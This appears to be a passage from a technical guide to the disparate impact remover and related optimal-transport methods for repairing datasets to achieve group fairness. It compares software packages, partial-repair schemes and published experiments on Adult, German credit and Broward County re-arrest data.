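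The second worldview also has a moral version, which accepts that the groups may differ in the relevant qualities but holds that a decision should ignore differences outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) describes a related position in which groups have equal potential at birth but later injustice makes them unequal. In its example, members of a poorer group more often have to take odd jobs instead of the unpaid internships that would make them good salespeople. Whether this justifies equal hiring rates depends on one's theory of justice.

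The moral version seems necessary to justify repairing a feature such as weekly hours. Women in Adult report shorter hours than men, and the difference is probably not a measurement error. One can still argue that it should not affect women's access to credit, or that hours are a poor measure of what a lender wants to know.

Evidence rarely settles which worldview is right. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of predicting whether offenders will commit another crime. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime, the recorded reoffending rates will differ even if the true rates are equal, and the true rates are usually impossible to measure. Johndrow and Lum, who repaired criminal records from Florida, cite research finding that African American drug users are arrested at several times the rate of Caucasian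 users, although both groups use drugs at roughly the same rate. They argue that without adequate evidence of a difference in reoffending, the "null hypothesis" should be that there is none. This default is reasonable where the records are clearly skewed, but it decides who bears the burden of proof and does not show that the groups are equal.

Biased measurement can also exaggerate a real difference between groups. Friedler and colleagues show that, in that case, equalising the groups discriminates against the group that performs better, while relying on the raw data discriminates against the other group.

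Even if the groups are equal overall, the remover also needs the data to rank people correctly within each group. Suppose the men's low scores are due to bad schools that half of them attended. The repair raises the scores of all the men, including those from good schools, so the men from bad schools still rank below them. Grouping people by school would address this more directly. Feldman and colleagues note that the groups in a repair need not be based on the protected attribute, and they mention a Texas law that admits the top 10% of every high school class to the University of Texas, where the grouping is by school, which is correlated with race.

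### Several protected attributes

Repairing a dataset for sex and race separately can leave differences between combinations of the two. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women. If 60% of white men and non-white women have high scores, but only 40% of white women and non-white men do, then the share is 50% for each sex and each racial group. There is no difference for either repair to remove, so the differences between the four groups remain.

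Feldman and colleagues therefore combine sex and race into four groups and align all four at once. They tested this on Adult by repairing the data for sex alone, for race alone and for both together, then training a support vector machine to predict income. They measured utility as 1 minus the balanced error. The joint repair reduced utility by about as much as the more harmful of the two separate repairs, rather than by the sum of the two losses. The researchers think this is partly because Adult is large enough to leave plenty of people in each of the four groups.

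The fairness measure for the joint repair was the average of three disparate impact ratios, each comparing one group with white men. An average can hide a low ratio for one group. For example, ratios of 1.1, 1.0 and 0.6 average 0.9, which is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, even though the group with a ratio of 0.6 is far below it.

Crossing attributes also changes the target. With four groups, the median is halfway between the two middle values, and every group counts equally whatever its size. If white men, the largest group on Adult, have the highest value at some rank, the target there is the midpoint between the values of two smaller groups. The number of groups also grows quickly, since two sexes and five racial categories make ten groups, and adding ten age bands makes a hundred. The smallest of these would limit the repair for everyone.

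### Software

Several packages offer the remover, but they differ in ways that affect the results.

| Package | Groups | Columns it repairs | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIF360 (Python) | one protected column | all other features | computes a new repair |
| holisticai (Python) | two groups | all the features supplied | computes a new repair |
| fairmodels (R) | any number | numerical columns the user selects | computes a new repair |
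| MATLAB | any number | continuous features, which the user can select | reuses the stored repair |

AIF360, a fairness toolkit originally from IBM, passes the data to BlackBoxAuditing, a package that the original researchers describe in PyPI's *Sample Implementation of Gradient Feature Auditing (GFA)*. To repair the data for combinations of sex and race, a user has to create a single column with a different number for each combination. The protected column remains in the repaired data, so the user has to delete it before training a classifier. After the repair, the code fills the protected column with the values of the first protected attribute listed in the dataset. If the dataset lists race first and the user repairs it for sex, the sex column will contain the values for race.

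Lale, a library that can run AIF360's remover, accepts several protected attributes and defines the combined reference group as people who are in the reference group for every attribute. For sex and race, that would be white men. This suggests that white men are compared with everyone else, which would not align white women, nonwhite men and nonwhite women with each other.

AIF360's documentation explains little of this. *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025) checked the online documentation of 20 fairness methods. For AIF360's remover, it found no description of the general approach, the kinds of protected groups the remover can handle or the definition of fairness it uses.

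In holisticai, the user marks which people belong to each of two groups. In Holistic AI's source code for *disparate_impact_remover*, the "fit" function does nothing, although in most machine learning software it learns something from the training data. The package computes a new repair for every set of people it receives, so the same person could get different values depending on who else is in the set. MATLAB instead stores the repair it computed on the training data and can apply it to new people.

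The fairmodels package sets the number of buckets by the fewest distinct values in any group, up to a maximum of 101, whereas Feldman and colleagues use the number of people in the smallest group. According to the documentation in `R/disparate_impact_remover.R`, sorting people into buckets usually changes the data slightly even at a repair level of 0, and the effect can be large if a small group has few distinct values.

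The effect is drastic for a yes-or-no column coded as 0 and 1, because the code creates only two buckets and divides them at the 50th percentile. In the earlier example, where 60% of women and 30% of men have a 0, the women with a 0 have a rank of 0.6 and land in the upper bucket. Every woman therefore receives a 1, which raises the share of women with a 1 from 40% to 100%. The men's values don't change, so their share stays at 70%. This happens at every repair level, including 0. Users of any package should compare the groups' distributions in each repaired column before training a classifier.

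## Choosing how far to repair

Full repair alters values that help to predict the outcome, so users who want to keep more accuracy may prefer partial repair. Partial repair can still satisfy the four-fifths rule, which requires a ratio of 0.8 rather than 1. It may also appeal to people who think biased measurement explains only some of the gap between two groups, although they will rarely know how much.

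The repair level, written λ, runs from 0 for unchanged data to 1 for full repair. Feldman and colleagues proposed two methods for partial repair, and del Barrio and colleagues later added a third. A level of 0.8 can remove most of the information about S with one method and none of it with another.

### Part of the way in value or in rank

Geometric repair moves each value along a straight line towards its fully repaired value:

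repaired value = (1 − λ) × original value + λ × fully repaired value

In the SAT example, the woman with 750 and the man with 500 are each at the 97.7th percentile of their own group, so full repair gives both of them 625 points. At level 0.5, she receives 687.5 and he receives 562.5, so the gap between them shrinks from 250 points to 125. The gap also halves at all other percentiles. The women's mean falls from 550 to 512.5, and the men's rises from 400 to 437.5.

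This method keeps people in the same order within their group. Feldman and colleagues also prove that repair at level λ moves each group's distribution by exactly a fraction λ of the earth mover's distance to the target, so level 0.5 moves it halfway by that measure.

Combinatorial repair counts positions instead of points. It takes the values that the different groups have at a person's rank, puts them in order, and finds the position ρ of the person's own value, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The median is at 1/2, and the person moves part of the way there:

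new position = (1 − λ)ρ + λ/2, rounded to a position that exists

With two groups, this definition provides no intermediate values for a partial repair. At the 97.7th percentile, the only values are 500 and 750. In their experiments, Feldman and colleagues therefore counted positions among all the values in the column. Suppose an hours column contains only the values 20, 35, 38, 40 and 60, and a person who works 60 hours has a target of 38. The target is two positions down, so a repair level of 0.5 moves the person down one position, to 40. Geometric repair would give 49, which is not a value in the column.

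Using only values that occur in the data helps with columns such as years of education, where a fraction may make no sense, but two members of the same group can swap ranks. The researchers conjectured, but did not prove, that a higher repair level always hides S better.

### Why geometric repair can leave the group visible

Del Barrio and colleagues object that geometric repair brings the groups closer in earth mover distance, while a classifier's ability to tell them apart depends on total variation distance. Two groups can move much closer in earth mover distance without overlapping at all, so a classifier could still tell them apart.

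Their example has one feature. In one group it is spread evenly between K and K + 1, and in the other between −K − 1 and −K. Full repair spreads both groups evenly between −1/2 and 1/2. Partial repair slides the two intervals towards each other without changing their width, which is always 1. Their starting points are 2K + 1 apart at first and (1 − λ)(2K + 1) apart after the repair. The intervals begin to overlap only when this number drops below 1, so

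total variation distance = min(1, (1 − λ)(2K + 1))

With K = 2, the groups start at 2 to 3 and −3 to −2.

| Level | One group | Other group | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 3 | −3 to −2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 to 1.75 | −1.75 to −0.75 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | −0.25 to 0.75 | −0.75 to 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 |

At level 0.8, anyone can still identify every person's group by checking whether their value is above or below zero. At level 0.9, the best predictor of S has a balanced error of 0.25, and a classifier that selects everyone whose value is above 0.25 picks half of one group and nobody from the other. A larger K keeps the groups perfectly separable at higher levels, up to about 0.99 when K = 50.

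This is an extreme case, since real features usually overlap before any repair, but the SAT example has a milder version of the same problem. If the college keeps its cut-off at 550 for geometrically repaired scores, it admits 33% of women and 3.6% of men at repair level 0.5. The ratio of these two rates is 0.11, and it does not reach 0.8 until the repair level is about 0.95.

Geometric repair has a reasonable defence. In *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold*, Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues (2022) applied it to a model's scores rather than to the features the model receives. They averaged the gap between the groups' selection rates over every cut-off. Geometric repair at level λ reduces this average to exactly 1 − λ times its original size. They also proved that no other adjustment of the scores achieves a smaller average gap without changing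 the scores more. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for another measure based on the distance between the groups' distributions.

An average over cut-offs makes sense when nobody has chosen one yet. According to *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020), by researchers at Discover Financial Services, this is usually the case while a financial company is developing a model. But once a lender has chosen a cut-off, only the gap at that cut-off affects its applicants. In the example with K = 2, every cut-off between −2 and 2 separated the groups perfectly before repair, while at level 0.8 only a cut-off of 0 does. The average gap is a fifth of what it was, but a lender whose cut-off is 0 still accepts all of one group and none of the other.

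The defence is also weaker for features than for scores. A user can only apply a cut-off to a score, whereas a classifier trained on a repaired feature can learn any rule that helps predict Y. If Y is related to S, and the feature still reveals S, the classifier can predict Y better by using whichever values separate the groups. Total variation distance therefore seems the better guide for the remover.

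### Repairing some records completely

Random repair, the alternative that del Barrio and colleagues propose, tosses a biased coin for each record. With probability λ the record receives its fully repaired values, and otherwise it stays as it was:

repaired record = B × fully repaired record + (1 − B) × original record

B is 1 with probability λ and 0 otherwise, and does not depend on anything about the person. At level 0.5, the woman with 750 points is equally likely to keep her score or drop to 625, and the man with 500 is equally likely to keep his or rise to 625.

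This limits the total variation distance to at most 1 − λ. We can pair each woman with a man of the same rank, so that full repair would give them the same score, and toss one coin per pair. With probability λ, both receive the shared score, so the values differ in at most a share 1 − λ of pairs. For any pairing, the total variation distance is at most the share of pairs that differ. Tossing a separate coin for each person gives the same two distributions and therefore the same limit.

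After random repair, a share λ of each group follows a distribution that is the same for both groups, and the rest follows the group's original distribution. The identical parts cancel out, so the distance between the groups is 1 − λ times the original distance. For the intervals with K = 2, it is 0.2 at level 0.8 and 0.1 at level 0.9, compared with 1 and 0.5 under geometric repair. These results assume that full repair makes the groups identical, which repairing columns one at a time may not achieve.

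The benefit is smaller in the SAT example, where the scores overlap even before any repair. The table shows the men's admission rate divided by the women's, with the cut-off fixed at 550.

| Level | Geometric repair | Random repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Random repair does better at every level in between, but it still needs a level of about 0.93 to satisfy the four-fifths rule. Certifying a whole dataset can require an even higher level. A predictor of sex with a balanced error of 0.154, like the one for Adult, implies a total variation distance of at least 0.69. Random repair would need a level of about 0.96 or higher to bring this distance below the 0.028 needed for Adult's certificate, even if it could handle every column. Protecting against every possible classifier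 therefore leaves little room for partial repair.

Two other methods let users control the distance more directly. In *Optimal Pre-Processing to Achieve Fairness and Its Relationship with Total Variation Barycenter* (2021), the user sets the maximum total variation distance between the repaired groups, and an optimisation finds the smallest change to the data that meets that limit. *Optimisation Strategies for Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) replaces the single level with a tolerance for each value in the repaired data. Setting every tolerance to zero gives full repair, and larger tolerances allow a larger distance.

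### The cost of a coin toss

Random repair treats similar people differently by chance. Suppose the college uses a repair level of 0.5 and a cut-off of 550, and two men each have 500 points. One keeps his score and is rejected, while the other rises to 625 and gets in. Random repair can also change the order of people within a group. A man with 475 points whose record is repaired receives 587.5 and overtakes the man who kept his 500. Geometric repair avoids both problems.

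The coin decides the outcome for women with scores between 550 and 650, who get in only if their record is left alone, and for men with scores between 450 and 550, who get in only if their record is repaired. That is about 34% of the women and 16% of the men. A rejected applicant in these ranges could not learn from the decision how to do better.

Group statistics do not reveal whether a model's decision about an individual is arbitrary. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2023) examines five methods of making classifiers fairer and compares models that differ only in their random starting point. These models can have similar accuracy and group fairness yet disagree about the same individual. Fairness methods can increase this disagreement even when accuracy and group fairness look good.

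*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) argues that randomness can be fairer when there are too few places, because it gives a qualified candidate some chance instead of none. But it adds that the form of randomness has to suit the problem, and random repair does not seem to. In the SAT example, a man with 450 points has the same chance of admission as a man with 549. A lottery designed to respect people's claims to a place would presumably give them different chances.

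### How much accuracy repair costs

Feldman and colleagues measured the trade-off on the repaired copies of Adult, German credit and Ricci from their certification experiments. Half of these were combinatorial repairs and half geometric, at levels from 0.1 to 1. They trained a linear support vector machine on Adult and German credit, and applied the exam's 70% pass mark to Ricci. Utility is again 1 minus the balanced error in predicting Y, so a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

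All three datasets failed the four-fifths rule before repair, and all three reached a ratio above 0.8 at some level of repair. Full repair reduced utility from about 74% to 72% on Adult, but on German credit it reduced utility from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than chance.

The researchers suspect that the difference lies in the outcomes, and they found that other fairness methods lost accuracy on German credit in a similar way. The result is still surprising, because full repair keeps applicants in order within their age group, and one would expect an applicant's rank among people of a similar age to help predict whether they repay. German credit is a small dataset, and the problem with ties may have affected columns with few distinct values, but the experiment does not separate these explanations. Whatever the cause, a fully repaired dataset is of no use to a lender if a classifier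 cannot beat chance on it.

Geometric and combinatorial repair produced similar ratios and utility at every repair level, and Feldman and colleagues conclude that either can be used. But the comparison did not include random repair, and the ratios came from particular classifiers, so the result does not settle the objection to geometric repair.

Some partial repairs pushed the ratio above 1, which Feldman and colleagues regard as unfair to the majority group. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the features still carry information about the group and that the classifier now uses it in favor of the minority group.

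### Random and geometric repair on Adult

Del Barrio and colleagues compared their method with geometric repair on 29,825 records from Adult. They trained a logistic regression and a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) on 27,325 of them, using age, education level, capital gain, capital loss and weekly hours. They then repaired only the remaining 2,500 records and did not retrain the classifiers. The experiment therefore tests how existing classifiers behave on repaired records rather than how well a model can learn from repaired data.

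The table shows the results of full repair. Repairing all five features together splits each person's record into several weighted copies so that the two groups match exactly.

| Classifier | Repair of the test records | Error | Disparate impact ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | none | 20.64% | 0.496 (0.437 to 0.555) |
| Logistic regression | one feature at a time | 21.32% | 0.940 (0.842 to 1.038) |
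| Logistic regression | all features together | 20.77% | 1.000 (0.905 to 1.095) |
| Random forest | none | 16.80% | 0.484 (0.429 to 0.540) |
| Random forest | one feature at a time | 21.52% | 1.091 (0.978 to 1.203) |
| Random forest | all features together | 20.45% | 1.000 (0.886 to 1.114) |

The logistic regression lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, while the random forest lost around four, which was most of its advantage over the simpler model. Retraining the random forest on repaired data might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

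The researchers looked for the level of partial repair at which the confidence interval for the ratio met the 0.8 standard. They averaged 100 runs of random repair because each run involves new random choices.

| Classifier | Repair | Level needed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | random | 0.3 | 20.68% |
| Logistic regression | geometric | 0.55 | 21.36% |
| Random forest | random | 0.5 | 19.27% |
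| Random forest | geometric | 0.5 | 20.76% |

Random repair had the lower error in both cases. But with the random forest, the two methods needed the same repair level, and geometric repair gave higher ratios at the upper levels.

The level of 0.3 for the logistic regression is hard to reconcile with the definition of random repair. At that level, about 70% of people keep their original features, and since the classifier is fixed, they keep their original predictions too. Even if full repair raised the women's selection rate to the men's, the ratio at level 0.3 would be only 0.7 × 0.496 + 0.3, or about 0.65. One possible explanation is that the method splits repaired people into copies. If the calculation counted every copy as a full record, repaired people would outweigh unrepaired ones, and the true level would be higher than stated. The same mistake would explain why the random forest's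 error at level 0.5 was 19.27%, when an even mixture of its errors on original and fully repaired records would be about 18.6%. The theoretical case for random repair does not depend on this experiment, but users should not expect a level of 0.3 to be enough.

### Picking a level on validation data

The right level of repair depends on the dataset, so the practical approach is to try several levels and measure the results on people whose records were not used for repair or training.

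1. Decide in advance on the lowest acceptable disparate impact ratio, the largest acceptable loss of accuracy, and the range of selection rates expected in use.
2. Set aside a final test set, and divide the remaining records into training and validation parts.
3. Compute the repair from the training part alone and apply it to both parts. De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo (2025), in *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data*, do this separately in each round of cross-validation.
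4. Train a new classifier at each level, for example at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and then in smaller steps up to 1, because geometric repair may do most of its work there.
5. On the validation part, record both groups' selection rates, the error in predicting Y, and the lowest balanced error that several different models achieve in predicting S.
6. Choose the lowest level that meets the standard set in step 1, and check it once on the final test set.

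The classifier's settings need tuning again at each repair level. *FairPrep* (2019), which presents software for testing fairness methods, found on the German credit dataset that tuning often raised accuracy and made the fairness results less variable. Without tuning, a difference between two levels may only reflect a poorly tuned model. Random repair also needs several runs at each level, and the number of people whose decisions change between runs is worth recording.

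The measured ratio should exceed 0.8 by a margin. With 2,500 test records, the confidence intervals that del Barrio and colleagues report extend about 0.1 on either side of a ratio near 1. With a validation set of that size, the measured ratio would have to be roughly 0.9 to give confidence that the true ratio is above 0.8. The final test also matters because the level that does best out of a dozen on the validation data will have done so partly by chance.

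A repair level can give a good ratio and still be a bad choice. If other models can still predict S easily, the ratio may depend on one cut-off and could fall sharply when the user selects fewer people. Testing the whole range of selection rates from step 1 will show whether this happens. A ratio well above 1 means the disparity has reversed, and a balanced error on Y close to 50% means the repair has left the classifier with nothing to learn from, as on German credit.

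Repair can make individual columns worse, so they should be checked as well. Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024), in *Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware data Repair using Optimal Transport*, measured how strongly each feature depended on sex among people with a similar level of education. They then divided the value after repair by the value before, so a ratio below 1 means the repair reduced the dependence. For geometric repair on Adult, the ratio was 0.003 for age and 0.22 for capital gain, but 3.1 for capital loss, which therefore depended on sex about three times as strongly as before. The cause may be tied values, since most people have a capital loss of zero.

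Langbridge and colleagues pair this number with a measure of damage that compares each group's distribution before and after repair. Measuring damage is useful because replacing every value in a column with the same constant would make the column independent of sex but also uninformative. If a column scores above 1 at every repair level, more repair will not help, and it is better to break the column's ties at random or leave it out.

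## Repairing several features together

Each column in a dataset can have the same distribution in both groups even when the columns together identify everyone's group. In a made-up example that isn't from the papers, a company gives applicants two tests and records each score as its difference from the average. In one group, each person's two scores are equal, and in the other, each person's second score is the negative of the first. Each test's scores have the same bell-shaped distribution in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1.

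The disparate impact remover changes nothing here, because the value at each rank is already the same in both groups. But the product of a person's two scores is positive for everyone in the first group and negative for everyone in the second, so we can use it to predict S with a balanced error of 0. A classifier can also treat the groups differently without using the product. For example, if the company adds the scores and accepts everyone with a total above 1, it accepts 31% of the first group and nobody from the second, whose totals are all 0.

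A less extreme difference can still violate the four-fifths rule. Suppose the scores are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.8 in one group and 0.2 in the other. A larger share of the first group then does well on both tests, and a cut-off of 3 on the total selects 5.7% of that group and 2.6% of the other. The ratio is 0.46, although each column has the same distribution in both groups.

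The proof by Feldman and colleagues covers only one feature at a time, so for datasets with several they rely on experiments to show that the result is fair.

Johndrow and Lum demonstrate the problem on 10,000 artificial records with two features, the second of which is a count. For each extra point on the first feature, the expected count rises by about 82% in one group and 11% in the other. They repaired each feature separately and fitted a linear regression to the repaired data. The predictions still had a much longer upper tail in the first group, where high values of the two features continued to occur together.

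### Optimal transport with five people

Repairing features together requires a way to match people across the two groups on all their features at once, and optimal transport provides one. It gives each group a total weight of 1, shared equally among its members, and moves one group's weight onto the other group's positions. To choose how much weight to move between each pair of people, it multiplies that amount by the squared distance between their features and minimizes the sum over all pairs.

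Suppose two women and three men have each taken a test and an interview, both scored out of 100. Ann scored 20 on the test and 60 in the interview, and Carl scored 30 and 50. The squared distance between their scores is 10² + 10² = 200. The table gives the squared distance for every pair.

| | Carl (30, 50) | Dan (50, 70) | Ed (80, 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (20, 60) | 200 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Beth (60, 40) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

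Each woman has a weight of 1/2 to send and each man has room for 1/3, so nobody can be matched with just one person. The solution is a transport matrix, which gives the amount that each woman sends to each man. Its rows must add up to 1/2 and its columns to 1/3. Carl's place is cheaper to fill from Ann and Ed's is cheaper to fill from Beth, while Dan's costs the same from either. The cheapest matrix is therefore:

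| | Carl | Dan | Ed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Beth | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The barycentre is the distribution that both groups can reach at the lowest average squared cost. With two groups, it follows directly from the transport matrix. For every matched pair, we place a point on the straight line between the two people:

new point = π₀ × (features of the person with S = 0) + π₁ × (features of the person with S = 1)

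Del Barrio and colleagues set π₀ and π₁ to the groups' shares of the population, here 2/5 for women and 3/5 for men. Ann and Carl's shared point is then (26, 54), which is closer to Carl because the larger group moves less. With a single feature and equal weights, the same calculation gives the remover's halfway point.

In the example with correlations of 0.8 and 0.2, the standard deviation of the total score is 1.90 in one group and 1.55 in the other. Moving both groups to their equally weighted barycentre changes the standard deviation to 1.72 in each, and the cut-off of 3 then selects 4.1% of each group.

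### Averaging destinations or splitting people

Ann is matched with both Carl and Dan, so she has two destinations, (26, 54) and (38, 66). Del Barrio and colleagues give two algorithms for total repair. The first gives each person the weighted average of their destinations, and the second replaces each person with a weighted copy at each destination.

| Person | Original | Averaging | Splitting |
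|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | (20, 60) | (30, 58) | 2/3 at (26, 54), 1/3 at (38, 66) |
| Beth | (60, 40) | (66, 62) | 1/3 at (54, 58), 2/3 at (72, 64) |
| Carl | (30, 50) | (26, 54) | all at (26, 54) |
| Dan | (50, 70) | (46, 62) | 1/2 at (38, 66), 1/2 at (54, 58) |
| Ed | (80, 80) | (72, 64) | all at (72, 64) |

Averaging gives women and men the same mean on each feature, 48 and 60, but their distributions still differ. A rule that selects everyone with a repaired test score of at least 70 picks one of the three men and neither woman. Splitting gives both groups the same points with the same weights, so any rule based on the repaired features selects equal shares of each. The test-score rule, for example, now selects two-thirds of Beth's record and all of Ed's, or one-third of each group's total weight.

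If the groups are the same size, an optimal plan can pair people one to one, and the two algorithms give the same result. If the sizes differ, splitting adds rows, but an optimal plan never needs more matched pairs than the total number of people minus one. In del Barrio and colleagues' example, groups of four and seven form ten pairs, so each group ends up with ten weighted points.

Splitting a record into weighted copies works well for training a classifier, because most classifiers can give records different weights and each copy can keep the person's outcome. It is harder to use for decisions about people. If copies carrying two-thirds of Beth's weight would be admitted and the rest rejected, the college must still either admit her or reject her. It could draw one of her copies by lottery, but her admission would then depend on chance, as it does under random repair.

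On the Adult test records, averaging did worse than splitting and no better than repairing each feature separately. Averaging gave an error of 21.8% and a disparate impact ratio of 0.94 with logistic regression, and 22.7% and 1.10 with the random forest. The ratios were almost the same as after separate repair, and the errors were somewhat higher. The confidence intervals for all these ratios include 1, so the experiment does not show that separate repair failed on Adult's five numerical features.

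Del Barrio and colleagues computed the transport plan from the same test records they used to measure the ratio. After splitting, the two groups contained identical weighted points, so any classifier that selected anyone would have had a ratio of exactly 1. This result is therefore no evidence that the classifiers would select new people from both groups at the same rate.

### A limit on lost accuracy

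Del Barrio and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how much total repair can reduce accuracy. Their Theorem 4.3 compares the lowest error any classifier can achieve when predicting Y from the original features and S with the lowest error any can achieve from the repaired features alone. The theorem assumes that the probability of a favourable outcome changes smoothly within each group. If the features of two members of a group are a distance *d* apart, their probabilities must differ by at most K × *d*, for some constant K.

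When the target is the barycentre, the limit is

lost accuracy ≤ 2√2 × K × √(π₀π₁) × W

where W, the Wasserstein distance, is the square root of the cheapest cost of moving one group onto the other. The last line of the paper's own derivation misprints this formula, but the correct version follows from the theorem.

The argument starts from the best possible classifier, which predicts a favourable outcome whenever its probability is above one half. Moving a person's features changes the prediction only if the probability at the new position is on the other side of one half. The extra risk of error for that person is then at most twice the change in probability. Smoothness limits that change to K times the distance moved, so the extra risk is at most 2K times the distance. Averaging over everyone gives the formula. The barycentre is the common target for the two groups that minimises this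 upper bound, which is the theoretical reason for choosing it. Another target might still lose less accuracy in practice, and del Barrio and colleagues acknowledge that an upper bound can only offer guidance.

The limit can be very loose. In the SAT example, the means differ by 150 points and the standard deviations by 50, so W is √(150² + 50²), or about 158. Suppose the groups are equally large and 100 extra points raise the chance of success by at most 10 percentage points, so that K is 0.001. The limit on the loss is then 22 percentage points. In the Ricci data, smoothness fails altogether because the outcome jumps from fail to pass at a combined score of 70%, so no value of K works for scores arbitrarily close to that mark.

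A more serious problem is that the theorem is false as stated. Suppose weekly hours have the same distribution among women and men, and every man but no woman in the records has a favourable outcome. No values need to move, so W is 0 and the theorem implies that no accuracy is lost. But a classifier that uses S can predict every outcome correctly, while one that uses only the hours can do no better than give everyone the same prediction, which is wrong for one whole group.

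The mistake is in the proof, which applies a separate rule to each group's repaired features. Only a classifier that knows S can do that. The limit is valid for such a classifier, but using S is disparate treatment and removes the guarantee of parity. The formula therefore limits only the loss of accuracy from moving the features. Withholding S causes a further loss, which can be large when the groups' recorded outcomes differ as much as they do on Adult.

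### Repairing each feature in turn

Johndrow and Lum reach joint independence without matching people across groups. They repair the features one after another, and take the earlier repairs into account each time:

1. Repair the first feature using each person's rank among people with the same S.
2. For the second feature, find the person's rank among people who have the same S and the same repaired first feature.
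3. Replace the second feature with the value at that rank in the whole population.
4. Continue in the same way, comparing each person with people who have the same S and the same values of all the features repaired so far.

After the third step, the repaired second feature has the same distribution for every combination of group and repaired first feature. Together, the two repaired features therefore contain no information about S, and the same argument applies to every later feature.

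In the example with two tests, the first score stays as it is, and the second becomes (x₂ − ρx₁) / √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation in the person's group. Someone with a score of 1 on both tests gets a repaired second score of 0.33 in the group with a correlation of 0.8, and 0.82 in the group with a correlation of 0.2. The repaired score is higher in the group with the lower correlation because the first score is a weaker predictor of the second there.

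This method removes the features' connections with one another as well as their connection with S, even if the features were related in the same way in both groups. Information that two features share stays in whichever one comes first, and the later feature keeps only what cannot be predicted from S and the earlier features. In the original example, where the second score is always *a* or −*a*, nothing is left over, and the method replaces the second score with a random number. The later features also become harder to interpret. A repaired count of prior arrests now means how high the count is for someone of that race with a similar repaired age, rather than the number adjusted for race.

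Few people share the same values on several features, so Johndrow and Lum estimate the ranks with regression models. For a count or a yes-or-no feature, they still break ties at random, but the model's probabilities set the range for each rank. If female is coded as 0 and the model gives people of a certain race and criminal record a 20% chance of being female, a man with that race and record gets a random rank between 0.2 and 1.

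The method still needs each feature's values to have an order. Sex was the only categorical feature that Johndrow and Lum repaired, and the order of its two values does not matter. One could split a column such as occupation into yes-or-no columns, but the repaired columns would be independent of one another, so some people would end up with two occupations and others with none.

### Predicting re-arrest in Florida

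Johndrow and Lum applied their method to criminal records from Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica had collected for an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. The protected attribute was race, and the outcome was re-arrest within two years of release. They repaired age first, then the number of adult prior offences, then three variables counting juvenile charges, and finally sex. They repaired features with complicated distributions early, when the models included fewer other variables.

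Because the repair involves random ranks, the researchers created 50 repaired datasets and averaged the predictions, which limits the effect of chance on any individual. The repair lowered a random forest's AUC for predicting re-arrest only from 0.72 to 0.71, compared with 0.70 for COMPAS. Before the repair, the forest gave African Americans high risk scores much more often than other people, but afterwards the distributions of scores were nearly identical across races.

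The table shows the results of predicting re-arrest for everyone with a risk above 50%. The favourable outcome here is a prediction of no re-arrest.

| | African American | Caucasian | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, among people not re-arrested: before | 24% | 13% | 12% |
| after | 18% | 22% | 19% |
| Re-arrested, among people flagged: before | 71% | 67% | 66% |
| after | 75% | 63% | 65% |
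| Correct predictions: before | 67% | 68% | 67% |
| after | 67% | 68% | 70% |

The groups' rates of wrongly flagged people moved much closer together, although the method is not designed to equalize error rates. The rate fell for African Americans but rose for the other two groups. A flag also became a less consistent indicator of re-arrest across groups, as the gap in re-arrest rates between flagged African Americans and flagged Caucasians grew from 4 percentage points to 12. Whether this counts against the repair depends on how well arrests measure reoffending, and Johndrow and Lum doubt that they measure it well.

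Because the repair depends on how well its regression models fit, Johndrow and Lum advise against automating the process, and they check each model's fit separately for each race. They also measured the association between every pair of variables after repair and found it close to zero in most cases. As they note, this only rules out two-way relationships. It could not detect a correlation between two features that differs by race, which feature-by-feature repair also misses. The forest's similar scores across races are better evidence, because a forest can use combinations of features, but a forest trained to predict race would have been a more direct test.

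### Units, rankings and sparse data

The result of optimal transport depends on the units of the features. If the company scores its interviews out of 1,000 instead of 100, differences in interview scores count a hundred times as much in the squared distance. The plan with the smallest total squared distance then matches Ann with Ed and Dan, and Beth with Carl and Dan, so Ann and Beth exchange partners although nothing about them has changed. On Adult, a difference of $1,000 in capital gains adds a million to the squared distance, while a difference of ten years of education adds only 100. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation is a sensible default, but it also affects who is matched with whom. Methods based on ranks do not have this problem, although Johndrow and Lum's results depend on the order of the features.

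Joint repair can also reverse the order of people within a group. In the five-person example, Ann scored 60 on the interview and Beth scored 40, but after averaging Ann has 58 and Beth has 62. Ann was matched with men who had lower interview scores because their test scores were closer to hers. As De-Diego and colleagues explain, there is no single ranking of people when they have two or more features. Optimal transport preserves a weaker property called cyclical monotonicity, which means that no set of people could exchange destinations and reduce the total squared distance.

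With many features, a person's closest match in the other group may still be quite different from them. Suppose we divide the range of every feature into equal parts, so that there is one cell for each of 1,000 people. With one feature, a cell covers 0.1% of the range. With five features it covers 25% of each range, and with 20, the number in German credit, it covers 71%. So even if two groups came from the same distribution, a transport plan would pair dissimilar people and move both of them, which blurs useful information without making anything fairer.

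### Computing cost and recent methods

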